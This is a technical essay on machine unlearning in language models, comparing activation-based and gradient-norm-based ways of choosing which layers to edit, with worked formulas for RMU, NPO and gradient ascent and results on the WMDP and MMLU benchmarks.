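# Choosing which layers to edit in machine unlearning: activation scores and gradient norms

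## Unlearning, layers and the two benchmarks

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. The idea first drew interest as a way to comply with privacy law, because when a company deletes a person's records on request, a model already trained on those records still retains traces of them. Large language models, which are trained on a good share of the public web, have added other reasons for unlearning. Publishers want copyrighted text removed, and safety researchers want models that cannot help anyone build a pathogen or attack a power grid, even after a user has bypassed the model's refusals.

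The clean way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and retrain from scratch. That is far too expensive for a large model, so unlearning methods start from the trained model and try to approximate the retrained one. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) defines the goal this way, then loosens it because in practice there is no retrained model to compare with. Under the looser definition, the unlearned model should no longer hold the content of one set of texts and should keep everything else.

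The forget set is the texts or questions that represent the knowledge to remove, and the retain set is those that represent what the model must keep. In practice, researchers choose a sample for each set rather than dividing all the training data between them, as the textbook definition does. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a test of hazardous knowledge (WMDP) and an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and most later comparisons of layers build on the two. Its forget set for biology consists of research papers that the question writers had drawn on, and excludes the test questions. For the retain set, the researchers first gathered papers on general biology, but found that RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because training on texts too close to the forget set partly restores the removed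 knowledge. Any ranking of layers that uses a retain set therefore depends on which texts were chosen for it.

Many methods change only a few layers of the model. This limits damage, because unchanged weights keep what they held, although they may receive different inputs from the layers below. It also saves memory. Training normally stores a gradient for every weight it may change, plus running averages for the optimiser, so a method that changes three layers out of thirty-two needs much less memory than one that changes them all. It also saves time if the method takes its loss from a layer partway up, since the computation can stop there. Qiu and colleagues give both high resource use and lost performance as reasons not to tune the whole model.

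Editing only some layers requires choosing which ones. Li and colleagues tried candidate layers and kept those that worked. Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, object that choosing layers by results has no theoretical basis.

### What a layer does

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a running vector for each of them. This vector is the residual stream. In a model with seven billion weights it has a few thousand entries. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ does this:

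$$a^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(h^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(a^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun it refers to. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix (the down-projection) to return to the original size. Many researchers hold that MLPs store facts. Li and colleagues let RMU change only MLP weights for this reason, and Qiu and colleagues describe two methods, LUNAR and LaW, that change only the down-projection.

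An activation is the vector that a layer, or part of a layer, produces for a token during the forward pass. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so $h^{(20)}$ still contains whatever layers 1 to 19 added. A large $h^{(20)}$ is therefore weak evidence that layer 20 itself contributed much.

### Three meanings of "the right layer"

The claim that layer 7 is the right layer for unlearning can refer to any of three things. The read layer is the layer whose activations the unlearning loss uses. The edited layers are those whose weights the method may change. The storage site is the location of the weights that hold the knowledge, which might be one MLP, many MLPs, or a less orderly arrangement.

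The layers that RMU reads and edits can be far from the layers that store a fact. On Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model with 32 layers, Li and colleagues read activations at layer 7 and change the MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 7. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the weights that supply some fact about a virus are in the MLPs of layers 14 to 16. When the original model is asked about the virus, the early layers encode the subject of the question, and by layer 14 the residual stream has the form that makes those MLPs add the answer. After RMU, the stream leaves layer 7 as something close to noise whenever the text resembles the forget set. The MLPs at layers 14 to 16 then receive an input that no longer triggers them, so the answer never appears, even though their weights are unchanged.

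Li and colleagues raise this possibility, writing that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to pick the correct option from a model's activations, on every layer of the unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But a probe uses only activations, and in the example above these are noise from layer 7 upwards. It would not detect intact weights that nothing triggers, so the result is compatible with the knowledge being either hidden or removed.

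In their survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by this distinction. They count RMU among the methods that aim at suppression, where the model may still hold the knowledge but behaves as if it did not. They classify gradient ascent and its relatives as methods that aim at removal, but doubt that these methods achieve it.

### The losses

An unlearning method consists mostly of a loss, a number that training reduces by adjusting the weights. Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to text $y$ after prompt $x$.

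**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards. Normal training raises the probability of the text, and gradient ascent lowers it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This loss has no lower bound. As the probability goes to zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so training keeps changing the model to lower the loss long after the model has stopped producing the text. If the method runs for too long, it ruins the model's language in general.

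**Gradient difference**, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. Some versions replace the second term with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are). Either way, the first term has no lower bound, and the two terms can push the same weights in opposite directions.

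**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, changes the forgetting term itself. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. The forget set supplies the worse answers, and the half of the formula that deals with better ones drops out. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the original model, frozen, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$:

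$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The behaviour is easier to see with $r$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The loss on one example is then $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta})$, which can never fall below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound for NPO's greater stability. Differentiating gives

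$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f} \; \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}} \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which is the gradient of gradient ascent with a weight in front. At the start the two models are the same, $r = 1$, and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, once the probability of the text has dropped to a tenth of its old value the weight is about 0.18, and at a hundredth it is about 0.02. NPO brakes as it succeeds. If $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the brake disappears and gradient ascent comes back, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

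This has a consequence for anyone who ranks layers by gradients. On the untouched model, where $r = 1$, the forget-set gradients of NPO and gradient ascent are identical, and both equal the ordinary training gradient with its sign flipped. A ranking by gradient norm computed before unlearning begins cannot tell these losses apart, even though they go on to treat the model quite differently. (Adding a retain term, as GradDiff does and as people often do with NPO, can change the ranking.)

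**RMU** ignores the model's output and works on the residual stream at the read layer $\ell$. Write $h_\theta^{(\ell)}(t)$ for the activation at token $t$ in the model under training and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(\ell)}(t)$ for the same thing in the frozen original. For a forget text $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens and a retain text $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens, the two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\; \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \big\| h_\theta^{(\ell)}(t) - c\,u \big\|_2^2$$

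$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\; \frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \big\| h_\theta^{(\ell)}(t) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(\ell)}(t) \big\|_2^2$$

and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$. The vector $u$ has length one and a random direction, which the method draws once and then keeps. The number $c$ sets how long the target vector is. So the forget term drags every token of a hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, while the retain term holds harmless text where it was. The weight $\alpha$ is large in practice, between 350 and 1,600 in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

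The first release of the method, called CUT, steered activations on hazardous text towards what its designers took to be the direction of a novice in the subject. When they examined why it worked, they found that the direction did not matter. The gain came from making the activation vectors longer, which made them hard for later layers to process. The designers replaced the novice direction with a random one, and the results held up.

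Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that RMU's forget term fails to converge when the original activations are already longer than $c$. Activations grow longer with depth, so a search over read layers that uses one value of $c$ is biased against deeper layers. The paper's variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces $c$ with a multiple of each text's original activation length.

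In RMU, the edited layers must be at or below the read layer, because a loss computed at layer $\ell$ doesn't depend on the weights above $\ell$, and their gradient is exactly zero. GradDiff and NPO compute their loss at the output, so any layer can be edited.

### WMDP and MMLU

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a web page about the first release, gives 4,157, so both counts appear in the literature. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions based on accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

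The benchmark's questions test a proxy for hazardous knowledge, because a public list of questions about how to make weapons would itself help people make them. They cover related knowledge that someone would need to learn first, or components of a larger task. To check how well the proxy works, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence for the proxy, though it comes from one model and one method.

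Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on average, which is the target for unlearning. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can only avoid the right answer that reliably if it still has the knowledge to identify it. With 1,273 questions, a guessing model will score within about 2.4 points of 25% by chance 95% of the time, so small differences between two layer choices near 25% mean little.

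Li and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity. They kept the chemistry questions for measurement because they were unsure that removing chemical knowledge was worth the harm to the model's other abilities.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an older test of general knowledge in the same format, with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Its subjects include high-school macroeconomics, college biology and professional law. Unlearning should lower a model's WMDP score while leaving its MMLU score unchanged.

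WMDP and MMLU scores are useful only when read together. A model that answers "A" to every question gets about 25% on both, which looks like perfect forgetting on WMDP but shows on MMLU that the model is broken. An unedited model keeps its original MMLU score but has forgotten nothing. Real methods fall in between, and some that look partly successful on WMDP alone remove more general knowledge than hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B starts at 63.7% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU. When Li and colleagues applied SSD, a method that dampens weights which matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, biology fell to 50.2% and MMLU to 40.7%. With LLMU, another earlier method, MMLU fell by more than 13 points and biology by only about 4.

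Even the two benchmarks together can mislead, because MMLU averages over many subjects, most of them unrelated to the forget set. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only one point, but its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance level. Much of the lost knowledge is presumably legitimate and useful to a medical student. A layer choice could therefore barely change the overall score and still do a lot of damage to knowledge closely related to the target.

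Even so, researchers still use WMDP and MMLU together. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports results on both, with RMU as the main baseline.

### Two recipes for choosing

Li and colleagues found their read layer by search, trying layers from the third to the last. That takes many unlearning runs, and a cheaper way would be to score every layer once, before any unlearning, and edit the layers that come out on top. Qiu and colleagues sort the methods that score parts of a model on data into two families. Applied to whole layers, the rival recipes are these:

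- Rank layers by activations: run the forget set, and usually the retain set, forward through the model and choose the layers whose activations respond most strongly or most selectively to the unwanted material.
- Rank layers by gradient norm: run the texts forward, compute a loss, run a backward pass to get its derivatives with respect to each layer's weights, and choose the layers where the vector of derivatives is longest.

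## The case for choosing layers by activations

A layer can respond strongly to a text in several senses, and each gives a different score. Let $z^{(l)}(t)$ be the vector that someone records at layer $l$ for token $t$. The simplest score is the average length of this vector over the forget set:

$$N_f(l) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\; \frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \big\| z^{(l)}(t) \big\|_2$$

Here $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, and $N_r(l)$ is the same average over the retain set. A large $N_f(l)$ may only mean that every text produces long vectors at that layer, so the next two scores compare the sets, by subtraction or by division:

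$$D(l) = N_f(l) - N_r(l), \qquad R(l) = \frac{N_f(l)}{N_r(l) + \epsilon}$$

$R(l)$ is the forget-to-retain ratio, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) uses a ratio of this form to score single neurons, then switches off those that are much more important for the forget set than for the retain set.

All of these use only the length of the vectors. If the two sets produced vectors of equal length that pointed in quite different directions, none of the scores would register it. Separability scores use the whole vector. One version averages the vectors of each text into a single vector $\bar z^{(l)}(x)$, averages again over each set to get $\mu_f^{(l)}$ and $\mu_r^{(l)}$, and measures every text along the line between the two means:

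$$p^{(l)}(x) = \frac{\mu_f^{(l)} - \mu_r^{(l)}}{\big\|\mu_f^{(l)} - \mu_r^{(l)}\big\|_2} \cdot \bar z^{(l)}(x), \qquad S(l) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\, p^{(l)} - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\, p^{(l)}}{\mathrm{sd}\big(p^{(l)}\big)}$$

The denominator is the typical spread of $p^{(l)}$ within a set, so $S(l)$ measures the gap between the two sets in units of that spread. Statisticians call this Cohen's $d$. A related measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random forget text lies further along the line than a random retain text. It is 0.5 when the sets overlap completely and 1 when they don't overlap.

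The choice of formula can decide which layer wins. In this invented example, which for simplicity computes separability from lengths alone, the four scores pick three different layers:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, forget set | 11 | 41 | **102** |
| Mean length, retain set | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Spread between texts | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | **2** |
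| Ratio | **1.10** | 1.025 | 1.02 |
| Separability | 1 | **2** | 0.5 |

### From texts to a ranking

The computation itself is short.

1. Sample texts from both sets and cut them to similar lengths. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, took 5,000 texts from each set for biology and kept at most 1,000 characters of each.
2. Run every text through the unchanged model and copy the chosen vector at every layer as it passes. One forward pass covers all the layers.
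3. Discard the padding that fills out short texts.
4. Reduce each text to one number (the mean length of its vectors) or one vector (their mean).
5. Average over the texts in each set, apply the formula and sort the layers.

Step 4 involves an implicit choice between averaging the vectors' lengths and taking the length of their average. Two long vectors of similar length that point in opposite directions have a large average length, but the length of their average is close to zero. A score that averages the vectors first is therefore higher for layers where the vectors for all the tokens of a text point in a similar direction.

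The choice of tokens to average also matters. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of a prompt. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reads only the final token, because the model must produce the next word of the answer there. The final token makes sense for a question with a known answer. A research paper on virology has no such position, so a score on documents has to average over all tokens, including many, such as "the" and "of", that have nothing to do with viruses.

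An activation score also depends on which part of the layer is read. The residual stream $h^{(l)}$ contains everything written to it so far, whereas the difference $h^{(l)} - h^{(l-1)}$ contains only what layer $l$ added. Someone who believes that MLPs store facts can read the MLP alone. Mahmood and colleagues record three vectors in each MLP, which in Llama-type models are the outputs of the gate, up, and down projections.

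### What speaks for activations

*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image classifiers, argues that activations are a more direct signal than gradients because they show which internal units the model uses when it responds to the unwanted data. Its method needs only forward passes over the images of the class to be forgotten, and uses no labels, gradients or retained data.

Scoring layers by activations takes less computation than scoring them by gradient norms because it needs only forward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, and it requires keeping every layer's intermediate results in memory. Forward passes also work on models whose weights have been compressed to a few bits each. Mahmood and colleagues collected their activations from 4-bit models, using a single graphics card. The saving is small for unlearning methods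 that use gradient descent, since they already run thousands of backward passes and ranking the layers adds only a few more. It matters more when the edit itself needs no gradients, as in UnAct, or when deletion requests arrive often.

A second advantage of activation scores is that they need texts and a formula but no loss. By contrast, the gradient-norm ratio in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), for example, needs one loss for the forget set and another for the retain set. Activation scores avoid this arbitrary decision, although the table above suggests that the choice of formula is also arbitrary.

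Activation scores also suit methods like RMU, whose loss is a function of the activations at the read layer. If hazardous and harmless texts produce different activations at some layer, RMU can push the hazardous ones towards its random target without also moving the harmless ones. If the activations are the same, the forget and retain terms pull the same vectors in different directions. An activation score measures this difference before any training. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from this idea in *FALCON*, and object that existing methods find their layers by grid search, with no interpretable guide.

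Muizz and colleagues compared UnAct with SSD, the weight-dampening method, which measures a weight's importance by squared gradients. They used a small network trained to sort pictures into ten classes, and only five images of the class to be forgotten. UnAct ended 0.21 points away from a retrained model, while SSD damaged the network so badly that it ended about 90 points away.

Much of that gap comes from how each method decides how much to edit, rather than from activations. UnAct weakens a fixed fraction of the units per round, however few images it is given. SSD weakens every weight that scores above a threshold, and with five images its estimates are so noisy that far too many weights can pass. Muizz and colleagues themselves credit the fixed fraction with keeping the edit small. A gradient score that also used a fixed fraction might do just as well. UnAct also doesn't choose layers,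 because it only ranks units inside late layers that its designers fixed in advance, the last block of one network and the last four of another.

### Three finer scores

**FALCON** does rank whole layers. Hu and colleagues treat the activations of the forget set, $\mathcal{F}^{(l)}$, and those of the retain set, $\mathcal{R}^{(l)}$, as two random quantities, and choose the layer where they share the least information:

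$$l^* = \arg\min_l I\big(\mathcal{F}^{(l)};\mathcal{R}^{(l)}\big)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. It equals the sum of the two quantities' entropies, which measure how spread out their distributions are, minus their joint entropy $H(\mathcal{F},\mathcal{R})$, the entropy of the two taken as pairs. Entropy can't be computed directly for vectors with thousands of entries, so Hu and colleagues first compress the activations with principal component analysis, keeping enough directions to preserve 95% of the variance. They then estimate the density by placing a smooth bump on every sample and adding the bumps up, and calculate the entropies from that estimate. The rationale for the rule is that an edit aimed at one set should disturb the other least where the two sets overlap least.

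Mutual information is attractive because it detects any kind of dependence and does not change if a layer stretches all its vectors. But it is defined for pairs, such as the height and weight of the same person, and virology papers and Wikipedia articles have no natural pairing. The joint entropy $H(\mathcal{F},\mathcal{R})$ therefore depends on how someone matches the texts. If the matching is random, the true mutual information is zero at every layer, and any differences between layers come from estimation errors. These errors are likely to be considerable after a compression that keeps a different number of directions at each layer.

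The formula for several forget topics at once, such as biology and cybersecurity, also doesn't match its description. For each layer, it adds the information that each topic shares with the retain set to a multiple $\eta$ of the information that the topics share with each other. The method picks the layer with the lowest total. Hu and colleagues describe this layer as one where the forget topics are more entangled with each other, so that one edit can serve them all. But unless $\eta$ is negative, the formula favours layers where the topics are less entangled.

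FALCON combines its layer rule with a new forgetting loss, a way to stop the forget and retain gradients from conflicting, and a more elaborate optimiser. A good result for the full method would not by itself show that the rule chose a good layer.

**Activation signatures** are a form of separability score. Mahmood and colleagues wanted to remove a model's knowledge of eleven musicians and bands, including Beyoncé and Queen. They collected 604 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata and turned them into 5,824 prompts, some of them direct questions and some false statements. For each MLP, they averaged the activations over tokens and then over prompts, and subtracted the mean of a contrast set to get a direction, the signature. They then tested how well projecting activations onto the signature separates those that would leak the subject from controls.

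The AUC is 0.66 at layer 0 and 0.57 at layer 1, not far from chance. It rises to 1.000 at layer 2 and is at least 0.996 in the other layers the paper reports, 3 to 5 and 27 to 31. The score therefore rules out two layers but hardly distinguishes the rest. Cohen's $d$, which has no ceiling, separates them a little more, but its two highest values are 5.8 at layer 27 and 5.7 at layer 2, near opposite ends of the network. These layers are nearly tied, yet choosing one over the other would have very different consequences.

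The contrast set is also a problem because it consists of random noise rather than texts about other people. A direction that separates prompts about Beyoncé from noise will partly reflect features shared by all English prompts, which Mahmood and colleagues list as a limitation. A retain set would be the obvious replacement.

Mahmood and colleagues place temporary filters on MLPs with strong signatures, but give no explicit rule for which layers qualify. They then train a LoRA adapter, small matrices added to frozen weights, to reproduce the filters' effect permanently. The adapter changes the attention parts of the model, not the MLPs where they found the signatures. On TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, the method scores 0.99 out of 1 for resemblance to a model that never saw the forget set, against 0.45 for the best earlier method in the comparison. This result is impressive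 if it holds up (they ran each model once), but it is evidence for the filters and the training, with little bearing on how to choose layers.

**CRISP** scores something smaller than a layer. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites an activation as a handful of active features out of many thousands, and a person can often tell what a feature stands for. Ashuach and colleagues run a target corpus and a harmless one through the model and the SAE. For each feature $f_i$ they count the tokens on which it is active, $\phi$, and add up its total activation, $A$. They then compute

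$$\Delta\phi(f_i) = \phi(f_i, D_f) - \phi(f_i, D_r), \qquad \rho(f_i) = \frac{A(f_i, D_f)}{A(f_i, D_r) + \epsilon}$$

The method keeps the 5 to 50 features with the largest count difference and drops any whose ratio $\rho$ is below 3. The count difference ensures that a feature is active on many target tokens, and the ratio ensures that it is specific to the target. Training then reduces these features' activations on the target corpus while limiting changes to the residual stream on harmless text.

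For biology, the target corpus is abstracts on expert-level virology and the harmless corpus is general biology. This is a much closer comparison than virology against Wikipedia, which would also flag any feature that simply detects scientific prose. Li and colleagues found that RMU trains better with Wikipedia as its retain set, but the texts used for scoring can differ from those used for training.

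The chosen features mostly make sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, they include viral infections in mammals, the spread of infectious disease and mosquito-borne illness. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, one feature is labeled "flowers" and another "financial crises", but the first also responds to text on viral replication and the second to text on poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing such features presumably also makes the model somewhat worse on topics like flowers or financial crises.

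Ashuach and colleagues gave CRISP and RMU 200 hyperparameter settings each and reported the best on held-out questions:

| Model and topic | Method | WMDP | Related harmless subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
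| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | Original | 41.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| | RMU | 33.7 | 55.0 | 61.2 |
| | CRISP | 29.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

Tuning used half of the WMDP questions, leaving about 640 on biology, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points. This makes the two methods hard to tell apart on forgetting biology. CRISP better preserves school and college biology, where scores drop by 1 to 3 points, compared with 7 to 9 for the other method. For Llama, this advantage disappears on cybersecurity, where CRISP removes more of the targeted knowledge but also more general knowledge.

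This is decent evidence that contrasting activations on two corpora finds the right features, but it isn't evidence about layers, because CRISP doesn't rank them. For each model, the hyperparameter search picks between two preset lists of layers to read. In Llama, for example, the lists are every second layer from 4 to 18 and every second layer from 4 to 28. The edited layers are always 3 to 9, because earlier work had success with early layers. Counting the features that pass CRISP's filter at each layer would give a layer score, but a high count might only mean a better SAE, since each layer's SAE is trained separately and their quality varies.

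LUNAR, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), also starts from a difference of mean activations, but it selects the layer by testing where redirecting the activations works best.

### Depth, outliers and inherited content

Vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth, whatever the text. If every layer adds a vector of length $a$ in an unrelated direction, the squares of the lengths add up:

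$$\big\|h^{(l)}\big\|_2^2 \approx \big\|h^{(0)}\big\|_2^2 + l\,a^2$$

Ignoring the starting vector, the stream is then twice as long at layer 32 as at layer 8, even though every layer contributes equally. The stream can grow faster than this, because a later layer has to write a longer vector to have the same effect on a longer stream. Ranking layers by $N_f(l)$ would therefore tend to select the last few layers whether the topic is virology or cookery.

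Normalising by layer mostly solves this problem. The ratio $R(l)$ already does so, since growth that affects both sets cancels out. Subtraction does not cancel it, so the difference in the invented example is largest at layer 30, even though the forget texts stand out least there in relative terms. Adaptive RMU makes a similar correction in the unlearning method itself, and Kim and colleagues credit it with making later layers usable. The normalised ratios are close to 1, however, so sampling error can reorder the layers. Repeating the calculation on resampled texts would show whether the order is stable. Mahmood and colleagues resample in this way 50 times to put a confidence interval on the strength of each signature.

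Outlier tokens can also distort activation scores. In many language models, the first token of a text, and sometimes a punctuation mark, has an activation that is many times longer than the rest and barely depends on the content. Suppose that a text has 100 tokens, that ordinary tokens have length 60 on forget texts and 50 on retain texts, and that the first token always has length 5,000. The ratio for ordinary tokens is 1.2. Including the first token raises the averages to 109.4 and 99.5, which lowers the ratio to 1.10. Squaring the lengths would distort the score much more, because the first token would make up about 99% of the total.

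Dropping the first token, clipping extreme values or taking a median instead of a mean keeps a few huge activations from dominating a layer's score. CRISP's count of active tokens already avoids this problem, because a token with a huge activation counts once, like any other active token. Such corrections can also remove useful signal when the relevant tokens are rare. If a hazardous document names the crucial gene three times in 500 tokens, the size of those three activations doesn't affect the median. Dropping only tokens known to cause the problem, such as the first, seems safer than trimming every large activation.

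The hardest objection to answer is that a concept can be highly separable at a layer that didn't supply it. For example, a concept that layer 6 writes to the residual stream is still there at layer 20. One answer is to record only what each layer adds, $h^{(l)} - h^{(l-1)}$, which also removes most of the growth with depth. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since layer 20 may add something distinctive only because of what layer 6 wrote.

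Even the right vector can mislead if the score ignores what it does further on. UnAct ran into this when Muizz and colleagues moved from a convolutional network to a vision transformer, which has a residual stream like a language model's. Scoring MLP neurons by their mean activation left the model's ability to recognise the class almost intact. A neuron in a transformer affects the output only through the direction it writes to the stream, and a very active neuron may write in a direction irrelevant to the class. So they scored each neuron $j$ by its contribution to the class instead:

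$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \frac{g_j(x)\,\big(w_j \cdot u_c\big)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $g_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, $w_j$ is the vector the neuron writes, $u_c$ is the direction in the stream that raises the score of class $c$, and $\sigma(x)$ is the final rescaling. Computing this score still takes only forward passes. With it, the method ended 11.5 points from a retrained model, compared with 33.7 for SSD. The tests included only one transformer, and the formula ignores any effect that passes through later layers. Still, this result is the most relevant one here to language models, and it is evidence against using plain activation size as a score.

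A supporter of activation scores can answer that the origin of a concept doesn't always matter. RMU needs hazardous and harmless texts to differ at the read layer, whichever layer made them differ. On this view, a score on $h^{(l)}$ is a reasonable guide to the read layer but a poor guide to the edited layers, where it would be better to score the layer's own output, weighted by its effect. That seems right, so we can't say which layer activations favour without specifying what the layer is for.

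A single ranking is also appropriate only if one layer suits the whole forget set. Kim and colleagues tested this by transplanting activations between two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on facts about invented authors and one not trained on the forget set. They copied the first model's residual stream at one layer, for the final token only, into the second model, which then completed its prediction. The second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens on its own and all of them with the transplant. Because a transplant at the last layer is bound to succeed, they looked for the earliest layer at which it worked, and this varied widely between inputs.

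Their method therefore picks a layer for each input. It uses the logit lens to convert the residual stream at every layer into a prediction, then finds the earliest layer from which the correct token remains the top prediction. On the middle-sized forget set of TOFU, this scored 0.89 for resemblance to the model without the knowledge, against 0.54 for LUNAR and 0.14 for RMU, though the method also changes the loss. Selecting the layer still takes only forward passes but, unlike averaging over unlabelled documents, requires knowing which token the model should no longer produce.

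## The case for choosing layers by gradient norm

An activation score leaves out what later layers do with a layer's output, which is why plain activation size failed on UnAct's vision transformer. A gradient includes it. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight changes, after every later layer has responded. The gradient norm of layer $l$ is the length of the vector of these rates over all of the layer's weights, $\theta^{(l)}$:

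$$I(l) = \big\| \nabla_{\theta^{(l)}} \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) \big\|_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, which unlearning tries to raise. A weight that cannot affect the model's predictions on these texts adds nothing to the norm, however active its layer is. With $I_r(l)$ for the same quantity on the retain set, the forget-to-retain ratio is

$$\mathrm{Sig}(l) = \frac{I(l)}{I_r(l) + \varepsilon}$$

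where $\varepsilon$ is again a small constant.

### What the norm bounds

Suppose someone adds a small vector $\Delta$ to the weights of layer $l$ and leaves the other layers alone. To first order, the forget loss changes by the dot product of $\Delta$ with the layer's gradient $g_f$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths:

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta + \Delta) - \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) \approx g_f \cdot \Delta \le \|\Delta\|_2 \; I(l)$$

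An edit of length $\rho$ can therefore raise the forget loss by at most $\rho\, I(l)$, and it reaches this maximum when $\Delta$ points along the gradient. If two layers have gradient norms of 4 and 1, the best small edit to the first raises the forget loss four times as much as the best edit of the same length to the second.

The ratio takes one more step. The same inequality limits the change in retain loss to $\rho\, I_r(l)$. If each layer may raise the retain loss by at most $\delta$, even in the worst case, its edit can be no longer than $\delta / I_r(l)$. The most it can then add to the forget loss is

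$$\frac{\delta}{I_r(l)} \; I(l) \approx \delta \; \mathrm{Sig}(l)$$

*Forgetting Only What Matters* justifies its layer rule with the same two inequalities and presents the rule as a good greedy choice rather than a global optimum.

The worst case may never arise, though. If the forget and retain gradients of a layer are at right angles, an edit along the forget gradient leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order, however large $I_r(l)$ is. More generally, the best edit that leaves the retain loss unchanged raises the forget loss by $\rho\, I(l) \sin\psi$, where $\psi$ is the angle between the two gradients, and this doesn't depend on $I_r(l)$. Suppose one layer has two gradients of length 5 at right angles, and another has forget and retain gradients of lengths 2 and 1 that point the same way. The ratio favours the second layer by 2 to 1, but only the first can be edited to raise the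 forget loss without changing the retain loss to first order.

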